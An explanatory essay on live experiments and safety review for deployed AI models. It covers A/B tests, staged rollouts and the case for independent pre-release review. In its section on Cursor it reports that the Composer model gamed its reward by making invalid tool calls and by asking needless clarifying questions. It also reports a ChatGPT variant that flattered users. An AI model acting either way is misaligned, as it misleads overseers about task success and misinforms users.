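# Safety review and live experiments on deployed AI models

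## How AI companies change and test models already in use

AI companies keep changing their chatbots and coding assistants after release. OpenAI alters ChatGPT, Anthropic alters Claude and Meta alters the AI characters on Instagram while people are using them, so the same app may behave differently on Monday and Friday. Often a company tries a change on some of its users before giving it to all of them. A live experiment is a change shown to some real users to learn from what happens, and each version of the model or product being tested is a variant. People disagree about whether someone should examine a variant for possible harm before users meet it, how thoroughly, and how much delay that is worth. This examination is a safety review if the people or tools conducting it can influence whether the variant goes ahead.

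### What a company can change

A language model's behaviour depends primarily on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To change them, a company trains the model further, which takes longer than swapping in the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling out one update to ChatGPT's model on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, and that it had made five major updates of this sort in about a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta released eight new versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. The coding company Cursor ships retrained weights as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

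The system prompt is text that the company places ahead of every conversation, and the company can change it without retraining the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new prompt to tone down a model that flattered its users. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, shows that the old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. Even a small edit can hurt performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The company had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company removed the line four days after release because a broader set of tests had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

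Users can change default settings but mostly don't. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to turn the effort back up, but most people stayed on medium, and after about five weeks the company reversed the change.

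Routing decides which model answers each message. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search. Meta gave its AI characters an image generator that the model could call without the user asking for a picture.

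Defaults, routing and tools sit in ordinary software, so a company can change them as fast as it can ship a release or change a setting. Changing a setting can be very easy. For example, OpenAI lists a plug-in for its coding agent Codex that lets an engineer type "Move this experiment to 50% rollout." The plug-in comes from Statsig, an experimentation platform. OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig in September 2025, partly to "accelerate experimentation" (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). On Statsig's site, OpenAI's head of data engineering speaks of "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users".

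Nobody outside the companies has a full count of the changes. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* found five announced updates to ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. Many of the 92 were presumably ordinary software fixes with no bearing on safety, so part of the difficulty is working out which changes matter. Below, a "new variant" is a model with any change to its weights, system prompt, default settings, routing or tools, whether or not the law counts it as a modified model.

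### How an A/B test works

Companies usually run live experiments as A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version or a variant and compare the results. Microsoft tested 24 candidate models this way while rebuilding the system that suggests edits to programmers in GitHub Copilot. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail.

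1. Before the test, the team writes down what the variant should improve, for instance the delay before a suggestion appears. It also picks guardrail metrics, measurements that it watches because they must not get worse. For Copilot these included how many suggestions programmers accepted, how many they dismissed, and how much accepted code they kept.
2. The team draws a small random fraction of eligible users and splits them at random into equal groups. One group gets the variant and the other keeps the current version. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in results comes either from the variant or from chance.
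3. The test runs for a fixed period. Most of Microsoft's lasted at least 7 days and some lasted 14, so that weekdays and weekends both counted. The shortest took 5.
4. The team compares the groups and estimates how much of the difference chance could explain.
5. It adopts the variant only if the intended improvement appears and no guardrail metric has got worse by a statistically significant amount. Even then it holds back if the results are too uncertain or if its own staff have found faults by hand.

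One candidate shows why the guardrails are needed. On its own, the new model displayed suggestions 10.82% faster, but programmers dismissed 12.24% more of them, and the amount of suggested code that they accepted and still had 30 seconds later fell by 13.27%. Microsoft shipped the model only after also changing the software around it. In the test of that combination, the loss of retained code shrank to 3.25% and was no longer statistically significant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* notes that a result without statistical significance does not show that two versions are equivalent. Here the margin of error was 5.67 points either way, so the data also fit a true loss of nearly 9%.

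Microsoft cut four of the 24 tests short, in most cases because early results were clearly bad. A team can set a stopping rule, which is a condition chosen in advance that ends an experiment when it is met. Without one, people tend to check the results mid-experiment and argue about whether a drop is real.

What a test selects for depends on what the company measures. Nie and colleagues test every update to Meta's characters for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old. They report the result as a lift:

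lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

They calculate it for two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the proportion of the week's measurement periods in which a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The two need to be read together because a variant could raise depth just by driving away casual users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures. Neither measure shows whether the conversations benefited users, and Meta relies on separate safety checks for that.

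The cycle can also run with little human effort. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that automatically reads real conversations, looks for failures and writes new system prompts. One to three new prompts are then tested against the current one for about 48 hours, based on whether users come back the next day. Clinical reviewers must still approve each new prompt before any user gets it.

A variant's exposure is how many people use it and for how long. In a staged rollout, the company raises exposure in steps, say from 1% of users to 10% to everyone, with a check before each step. The practice predates chatbots. *SQR* (2018) treated raising exposure in online experiments as a balance between speed, quality and risk, and proposed an algorithm to recommend the next step. If a check goes badly, the company can replace the variant with the earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI's full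 rollback of its flattering model in April 2025 took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

### What OpenAI checks before a launch

In May 2025, after that withdrawal, OpenAI published a description of its checks. It ran offline evaluations of each new model, which are tests on prepared prompts or tasks with no real users, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, with extra testing for the most capable models. Once it believed the model was an improvement and had run the safety checks, it gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before deciding whether to launch.

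Only some of OpenAI's checks could block the release of a model variant that failed them. OpenAI wrote that these blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. It measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Some expert testers felt that the April model was slightly off, but OpenAI treated their unease as one consideration among several and gave more weight to the A/B results.

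The A/B test came before the launch decision, but the people in it were already real users. A check that can block a launch therefore protects everyone except those who were given the variant in the test. Anyone who proposes review "before release" has to say whether they mean before the test or before the launch.

In the same document, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, sometimes run an early testing phase for volunteers, and give hands-on testing more weight before a model reached any user.

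The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the system card, or safety document, that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the card, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy both on fixed test messages and in early A/B tests, where it had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

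By June 2026 OpenAI had a way to get some of the benefit of a live test without exposing users to the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent real conversations, deletes the old model's last answer, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts how often the new answers go wrong. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also tests only one answer at a time, so it can't show how a week of such answers affects a person. OpenAI says the results have informed its deployment decisions, but that doesn't mean a bad result would block a deployment.

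Companies now pay more attention to smaller changes too. OpenAI publishes safety documents for incremental updates on its *Deployment safety* page, including one for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change stays in limited release for a while before it is rolled out more widely.

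### A warmer chatbot

As a running example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users. The company that makes it thinks it sounds stiff, so it writes a variant with a warmer tone and shows it to 1% of users, or one million people, for a week. Another million use the current version for comparison. If the warmer variant brings more people back and earns more thumbs-up ratings, the company releases it to everyone.

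On 15 August 2025 (the date given in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before*, 2025), OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that the change might take up to a day to arrive and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published the August version's scores on tests it had created after the launch. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, 50% of that version's answers complied with the company's policy, compared with 97% for the version that replaced it. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and the scores do not show that the added warmth caused the failures.

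Changing a model's tone can also change its other behavior. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such models also become more sycophantic. Both effects occurred even though the instructions for making the answers warmer required every factual detail to stay the same.

A test on one per cent of users can also include many vulnerable people. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the imaginary chatbot has similar users, its test group includes roughly 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap. A variant may also harm third parties, meaning people who don't use the product, such as the colleague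 of a user whose anger the chatbot has encouraged.

One way to slow this experiment down is to limit the number of variants per week. The *SAGE* loop could test about ten a week, while Meta released eight in nine months. A cap mainly helps the reviewers, who can properly examine only so many changes in a given time. If they can review two a week and the engineers produce ten, the other eight have to wait or be released unexamined.

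Limiting the share of users exposed to a variant reduces the number of people a bad one can reach, though it doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload. The limit could instead set a minimum time between steps, so that the chatbot's maker has to keep a variant at 1% of users for a month before moving to 10%. That helps with harm that builds slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

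A single word like "speed" hides the tradeoffs between these quantities. Showing the warmer variant to 1% of users for a week produces the same total exposure as showing it to 7% for a day, a million user-weeks, but the one-day test cannot catch a harm that takes three days to appear. Testing ten variants on 0.1% of users each for a week also produces that total, but there are ten times as many variants to review.

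People fall into four broad camps on how to handle the warmer chatbot. Supporters of quick testing would run the experiment as planned, because they expect real use to reveal faults that testing before release misses, and they expect to contain the damage by limiting exposure and rolling back the change if needed. Supporters of prior safety review would not show the variant to any users until it had passed checks for the harms that warmth might cause. Supporters of consent would include only people who had knowingly agreed to take part. Supporters of risk-based limits would set the review, exposure and waiting time according to the risk of the change, with much stricter requirements for a new personality than for a new button.

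## The case for testing quickly on real users

Supporters of quick testing would put the warmer chatbot in front of a million people next week, mainly because they doubt that anyone can list in advance what people will do with it. OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use each one. It had earlier held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a single jump. It therefore thought it sensible to treat existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and infers that the way to make the next one safe is to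 study the current one in use, which is why it says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

### What offline tests miss

The newest statement of this position is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

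This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that prepared tests miss. But OpenAI found all of these faults through internal use, before any launch. The episode supports starting with a small, closely watched group, and leaves open whether a test should start with a million members of the public.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor want to test on real users because they find the person instructing a coding model much harder to simulate than the computer the model works on. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model only partly solves this problem, because it can't show how people would reply to a warmer chatbot.

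OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits, in which case the company might test them in secure settings or restrict them to trusted users. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the document subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The same worry applies to the warmer chatbot. If a variant stays in use until someone proves that it does harm, and the proof can only come from users, some users have to be harmed before it is withdrawn.

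### A launch without a control group

Supporters of testing reply that without experiments, users still get untested changes. If the company gives the warmer version to everyone on Monday and reports of distress rise by Friday, nobody can tell whether the new tone or exam season caused the rise. An A/B test helps separate the two because its control group goes through the same week without the change. Ronny Kohavi (2016), who ran experimentation at Microsoft, cites research in which about 90% of large randomised experiments held up when repeated, compared with 20% of studies without randomisation.

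Microsoft's experimenters found that staff couldn't tell good changes from bad by thinking hard, so the company needed experiments. As Pavel Dmitriev (2016) put it, "We are poor at assessing the value of our ideas." According to slides by Kohavi, about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft succeeded, and at its search engine Bing the figure was 10–20%. Success here means improving a product measurement, so most of the failures were probably useless rather than dangerous. These results show that engineers are bad at predicting what users will like, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that safety reviewers are bad at predicting what will harm users.

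Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, makes the moral argument for testing in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She holds that responsible innovators should test continuously, and that the public is wrong to find a randomised test more suspicious than an untested launch, a mistake she calls the A/B illusion. In her example, a chief executive wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. The executive may send everyone the old letter, or send everyone the new one on a hunch. If both are acceptable, Meyer argues, it should also be acceptable to choose each employee's letter at random and find out which works, since every employee gets a letter the executive could have sent them anyway.

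Meyer told Nautilus that people become chief executives for many reasons, but the ability to predict which policies will succeed isn't one of them.

Meyer's argument comes with conditions that people who borrow it tend to drop. Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) limits it to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, where those people stand to benefit from the answer and asking them first would spoil the result. The law scholar Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money from customers, and Meyer answered that her conditions exclude such tests. She also favours telling participants afterwards and having a group less invested in the study review the plan beforehand, though she warns that review boards can delay or block valuable research in ways that harm people.

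So the leading defender of corporate experiments wants most of them reviewed when nobody has asked the participants for consent. Her argument is strong against launching the warmer chatbot to everyone on a hunch, but much weaker against keeping the current version for another two weeks while someone checks the new one, because the company doesn't have to change the tone at all. It also leaves out third parties, who bear some of the risk and may not benefit from the result.

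### How much harm a small test can do

A small test limits the damage from a bad variant, and the limit is easy to work out:

extra harm = users × share exposed × weeks × added risk per user per week

Suppose that the warmer variant adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per week that a user comes to serious harm. The planned test shows it to 1% of 100 million users for one week:

100,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.00001 = 10 cases

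If the company skips the test, launches to everyone and takes four weeks to notice the problem, the result is 400 times worse:

100,000,000 × 1 × 4 × 0.00001 = 4,000 cases

Review also allows harm when it delays a safety fix, and the same formula can estimate the number of cases. If a fix removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 per week, each week it waits for approval allows 1,000 cases across the whole user base, as many as a hundred one-week tests of the bad variant would cause. A rule that holds every change for a month would delay such fixes too. The GPT-5 update of October 2025, for example, handled hard conversations about emotional reliance far better than the version before it, and each week's delay would have left people talking to the older version.

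However, a live experiment also delays the fix. Testing it on 1% of users for a week withholds it from the other 99 million people, which results in 990 more cases. Supporters of testing would say, often correctly, that nobody knows a change is a fix until they have tried it, but a safety reviewer can give the same reason for wanting more time.

The bound covers one test, and companies run many. Four hundred tests of equally bad variants, each on 1% of users for a week, also produce 4,000 cases. Supporters can fairly object that the right comparison is with 400 untested launches, which would produce 1.6 million. That is the right comparison if the company would have made all 400 changes anyway, but easy testing encourages companies to try more changes. A company that used to deliberate over one new personality a year may try ten a week once each trial takes little effort, and the 400 small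 tests would then replace only a handful of launches.

The total grows faster when more of the variants are bad. A team testing ten variants a week would reach 4,000 cases in 40 weeks if all of them were bad, or in about 15 years if one in twenty were. Nobody has published the proportion of bad variants for chatbots.

The calculation also assumes that the test catches the problem. If the test misses it, the company launches the variant, so a miss probability of m raises the expected harm to 10 + 4,000m cases. A miss rate of 1 in 400 doubles the total to 20 cases. At a miss rate of one half, the expected harm is 2,010 cases, nearly all from the launch. Small tests often miss rare harms because few or no cases occur in a small sample, so m may be large where the stakes are high. The formula also gives reversible and irreversible harms the same weight.

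### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor shows what quick testing looks like when a company takes it nearly to the limit. In March 2026 it described training its coding model, Composer, by what it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that actions which earned a high reward become more likely. Companies usually do this on simulated tasks. Cursor does it on customers' work, in a cycle:

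1. It records how users respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
2. It converts those responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. It runs the new version through offline evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and begins again.

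At five hours a cycle, that could mean 33 versions in a week. Cursor moves this fast partly for technical reasons. It had already used the method on Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the mathematics works only if the data comes from the same model that is being trained. After each update, the old data describes a model that users no longer have. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A week's review of each version would therefore slow Cursor down and also break the method, or at least force the company to change it.

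In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. The earlier Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Training on users also produced reward gaming, in which a model earns reward without doing what its makers wanted. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures, though its post doesn't explain how it found the problem.

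In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing whenever p is below 25%. Tab is meant to behave this way, because bad suggestions annoy users. For an agent that someone has asked to do a job, being able to avoid a penalty by doing nothing is a loophole in the reward.

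Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and complain when it fails them. This seems right for coding, where Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour. But this check depends on users noticing the problem and minding it. An edit with a hidden security hole can stay in the code for years, count as a success, and eventually harm people who never used Cursor. Users of a warmer chatbot may also respond to flattery with a thumbs-up rather than a complaint.

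### Many small tests or a few large ones

Economists have given quick testing some mathematical support. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) study how a company with a limited number of users should divide them among its ideas. It could run a few big tests that measure small effects precisely, or many small tests that can reveal only large effects. Big tests are better if most of the value comes from ordinary improvements, but if it comes from a few rare successes, the company should try more ideas on fewer people each.

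Statisticians call the second situation "fat tails". Suppose the chance of an idea having an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α for large x. A smaller α makes enormous effects less rare. The dividing line is α = 3, and Azevedo, Deng and colleagues' draft *A/B Testing* (2018) gives a rough derivation.

To avoid being fooled by noise, a company running small tests adopts an idea only if its measured gain is, say, 5 standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds about 7 standard errors. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of users in the test, so a larger test can detect smaller gains. The total value of the ideas above the threshold is proportional to n^((α−1)/2), and the value of one more user is proportional to n^((α−3)/2). When α is below 3, the first few users add the most value, so the company does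 better to spread users over many ideas. It does better to concentrate them on fewer ideas when α is above 3, because a tiny test is then nearly worthless.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses an α of about 1.31 for Bing. At that value, by the rough formula, a test on a tenth as many users keeps about 70% of the value of the full test, so ten small tests on equally promising ideas are worth about seven times as much as the full test they replace. If α were 4, each small test would keep about 3%, and ten would be worth about a third of the full test.

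The 2018 draft used data from nearly 1,500 Bing experiments with an average of about 19 million users each. If Microsoft had launched every idea, the main measure of quality would have fallen slightly. The draft estimates that running 20% more experiments on the same users would raise the gains by 18.49%. According to the draft, Microsoft could run these extra experiments just by no longer filtering ideas before testing them.

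The model doesn't justify skipping a safety review before the test, because it leaves out everything that happens to users during the experiment. Azevedo and colleagues justify the omission by noting that what a company gains after a launch dwarfs what it gains or loses in a week of testing. That is reasonable for search results but a poor assumption for a variant that might encourage a suicidal user. The thickness of the tails also depends on what is measured. Bing's short-run measures had an α between 0.84 and 1.32, but its two measures of long-run engagement had values of about 4 and 3.8, in the range where big tests work better. Bing's engineers considered the long-run measures more important, and dependence on a chatbot is also a long-run effect.

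If harms have the fat tail, this supports quick testing in one respect. A disastrous variant, like a huge success, stands out even in a small test, as long as someone is measuring the right thing. The company can then drop the disaster within days, while it can keep a great success for years.

But a disastrous variant still harms the users in the test, and testing more variants makes a terrible one more likely. If harm from each variant followed a fat-tailed curve of this kind (a Pareto distribution) with Bing's α of 1.31, the worst of 400 variants would typically be about 75 times as harmful as a typical single variant. With an α of 4, it would be about 4 times as harmful. No one has measured the tail of harms from chatbot variants, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the average can mislead. Testing each variant on fewer people reduces the total harm as long as harm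 is proportional to exposure. It helps much less when a single conversation, or a single action by an AI agent, can do most of the damage. In that case, filtering out even a few of the worst variants is worth far more than the ordinary ideas the filter delays.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer's A/B illusion is also a psychological claim, which she and others have tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Printing the precautions on the doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and hanging them on a poster scored 4.35. An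 experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other scored 2.74.

The pattern recurred in subjects from genetic testing to the design of self-driving cars, though not for basic income. Healthcare professionals showed it as strongly as lay people did. It was weaker but still present when the alternative to a test already left treatment to chance, with patients at a walk-in clinic getting whichever drug the available doctor happened to prescribe. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers coded, 18% of people judging a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging an untested policy.

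In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that arithmetic explained much of the apparent aversion to experiments. Imagine a dessert with dairy and another with peanuts, each unsuitable for a different 30% of guests. An experiment that assigns desserts at random will bother 60% of guests, even if none of them object to experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. The original participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and his colleagues paired ratings statistically, using new data on how closely one person's ratings of the two options agree. Across seven scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the worse option 3.44, which left no aversion to explain. They excluded the hospital and drug scenarios because of their design. For example, a director who tests badges against posters seems to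 be withholding a cheap, life-saving reminder from some patients.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Mislavsky et al*, stood by their finding and pointed out that the critics' research concerned low-stakes corporate experiments. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) gave a better answer by showing 1,955 people both policies and the experiment together and applying the critics' test. In every scenario except self-driving cars, four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. Opinion was more divided than the averages suggest, with 44% ranking the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37% ranking it as the best.

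Mazar and colleagues later reproduced experiment aversion when they repeated an original study, but not when they varied the scenarios in six others, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the successful repeat was evidence of robustness and that the variations had changed too much at once. A further exchange, including *Reply to Vogt et al*, was about what it means for an effect to generalise. On balance, the aversion looks real in some settings, and it depends a good deal on how the researcher describes the choice.

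Meyer and colleagues fear that organisations which expect outrage will launch changes untested or experiment in secret, and a chatbot maker could easily do either. But Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of options that people mostly accepted. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that a company can make its experiments acceptable by leaving out objectionable policies. Before testing the warmer chatbot on users, someone would have to find out whether the new version is objectionable.

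## The case for requiring safety review before any user is exposed

Supporters of prior safety review want someone outside the team that built the warmer chatbot to check it and have the power to reject it. Under the strictest version of their rule, no variant reaches any user, even in a small test, until such a person has approved it. The company would then have to show that a variant is acceptably safe, whereas today users, journalists and researchers mostly have to show that it isn't.

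The model for this requirement is drug regulation, which owes much of its power to a disaster. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill made a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI, reports that the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and 633 crates went out across the country. Nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recovered the rest. The following year Congress began requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Massengill's tests measured whether people would like the product, which is also most of what an A/B test measures through thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

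### What the proposals would require

*Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposes a similar requirement for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer would need a regulator's approval just before making a model widely available, and would have to submit its own test results and audits by outsiders.

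*Certified Safe* borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A company would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the company would plan an experiment for each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the company may deploy it.

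The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says the period before sale may be the strongest point at which to regulate, because companies have good reason to comply if they can't sell until they do. But it doesn't endorse a new agency, and many of the experts whose discussions it reports decided against an FDA for AI, at least in that exact form. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable systems, with independent audits.

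These plans mostly cover new models, but many changes to a chatbot don't involve one. If the company edits the system prompt to make its chatbot warmer, it wouldn't need a licence to train, because it trains nothing. The edit would matter to the regulator only if it broke a condition of the original approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal comes closer to covering such changes. Developers would declare foreseeable modifications in advance, and a substantial change outside the declared range would trigger further checks, such as an outside audit.

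A newer proposal, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), asks governments to require yearly independent evaluations of user welfare and safety. At the rate Meta updated its AI characters, a developer would go through about ten versions between evaluations. The strict rule, which covers every variant and every user, therefore goes well beyond what its likely supporters have proposed.

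### Why the builder should not have the last word

The argument for an independent reviewer starts with users' lack of information. Someone talking to the warmer chatbot can't tell which version they have or how it scored on tests of emotional reliance. Public documents don't help much. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* examined the websites and technical papers of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek around the end of 2025. The technical papers said little about how the companies protected individual users, and none of the websites named anyone accountable for it.

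Supporters of quick testing can answer that the company doesn't know either, which is why it wants to run the test. A partial reply is that sometimes nobody knows because nobody has had to check. AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out as a condition of entering the market. Similarly, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy until it had to withdraw a sycophantic model, and it was measuring sycophancy within about three months of promising to.

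The people who run a test also gain from a good result, because they have worked on the variant and want to launch it. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI pressured its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the company gave good A/B results more weight than its own testers' unease. But teams sometimes reject their own work. Microsoft's Copilot engineers held back a faster model because programmers kept less of its code. That decision also served the product, since a tool that annoys programmers won't succeed. The conflict of interest matters most for harms that don't hurt the product, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, which may even appear as a success in the test results.

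If one company holds back a model's new personality for a month of review and its rival doesn't, the rival may take its users. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, since none would then lose users by waiting. It is a weaker argument for an independent reviewer, because a compulsory delay for everyone would ease the pressure without one. A national rule would also leave companies exposed to rivals abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that requiring approval can also reduce competition. A multi-stage drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small companies may not have.

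Supporters conclude that someone who doesn't share the company's incentives should make the decision. How independent that person must be depends on which incentive is the problem. If a product team is too attached to its variant, a safety team in the same company might be enough, provided it doesn't report to the head of product. If the problem is competitive pressure, it affects everyone at the company, so the reviewer has to come from outside.

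According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, self-assessments and audits by hired contractors have consistently been of lower quality than audits by governments or accredited third parties. Some of the research it cites is from financial auditing, where auditors have detailed standards to check against. Reviewers of chatbots have much less guidance and may depend on the company to explain what they are looking at.

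Outside reviewers have their own incentives. An official who approves a harmful product can expect public blame, while few people notice the harm done by a delay. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry they regulate. The AI Now Institute cites Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. AI reviewers may also have a conflict of interest because running the tests can mean renting computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI products themselves.

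Funding is another problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute says the companies that the FDA oversees pay about half of its budget, and the AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees support 65% of its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees for AI companies, so that the regulator has enough money and needn't accept it from conflicted sources. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA negotiates its fees with the industry every five years and has to report back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. Both could be right, since a fee fixed by law, over which the companies have no say, would avoid most of AI Now's objection.

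### How drug trials protect the people in them

Drug regulation allows experiments on people with unproven products, but it requires one approval before the first human trial and another before sale. The first approval needs much less evidence, mainly laboratory and animal tests that show basic safety. Requiring someone independent to approve the plan for testing a chatbot variant on users would therefore be about as strict as medicine, while requiring the company to prove the variant safe before any user meets it would be stricter.

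This difference matters for harms that appear only in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that an approval gate works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. If nobody can identify a risk without real users, reviewers have to allow a few people to use the model first. The institute suggests sandboxes, in which a regulator watches a small release under realistic but controlled conditions, and early access for vetted researchers. Both could happen before the main approval. On this point, supporters of review and supporters of quick testing differ mainly over how many people should be in the first group and who should be watching.

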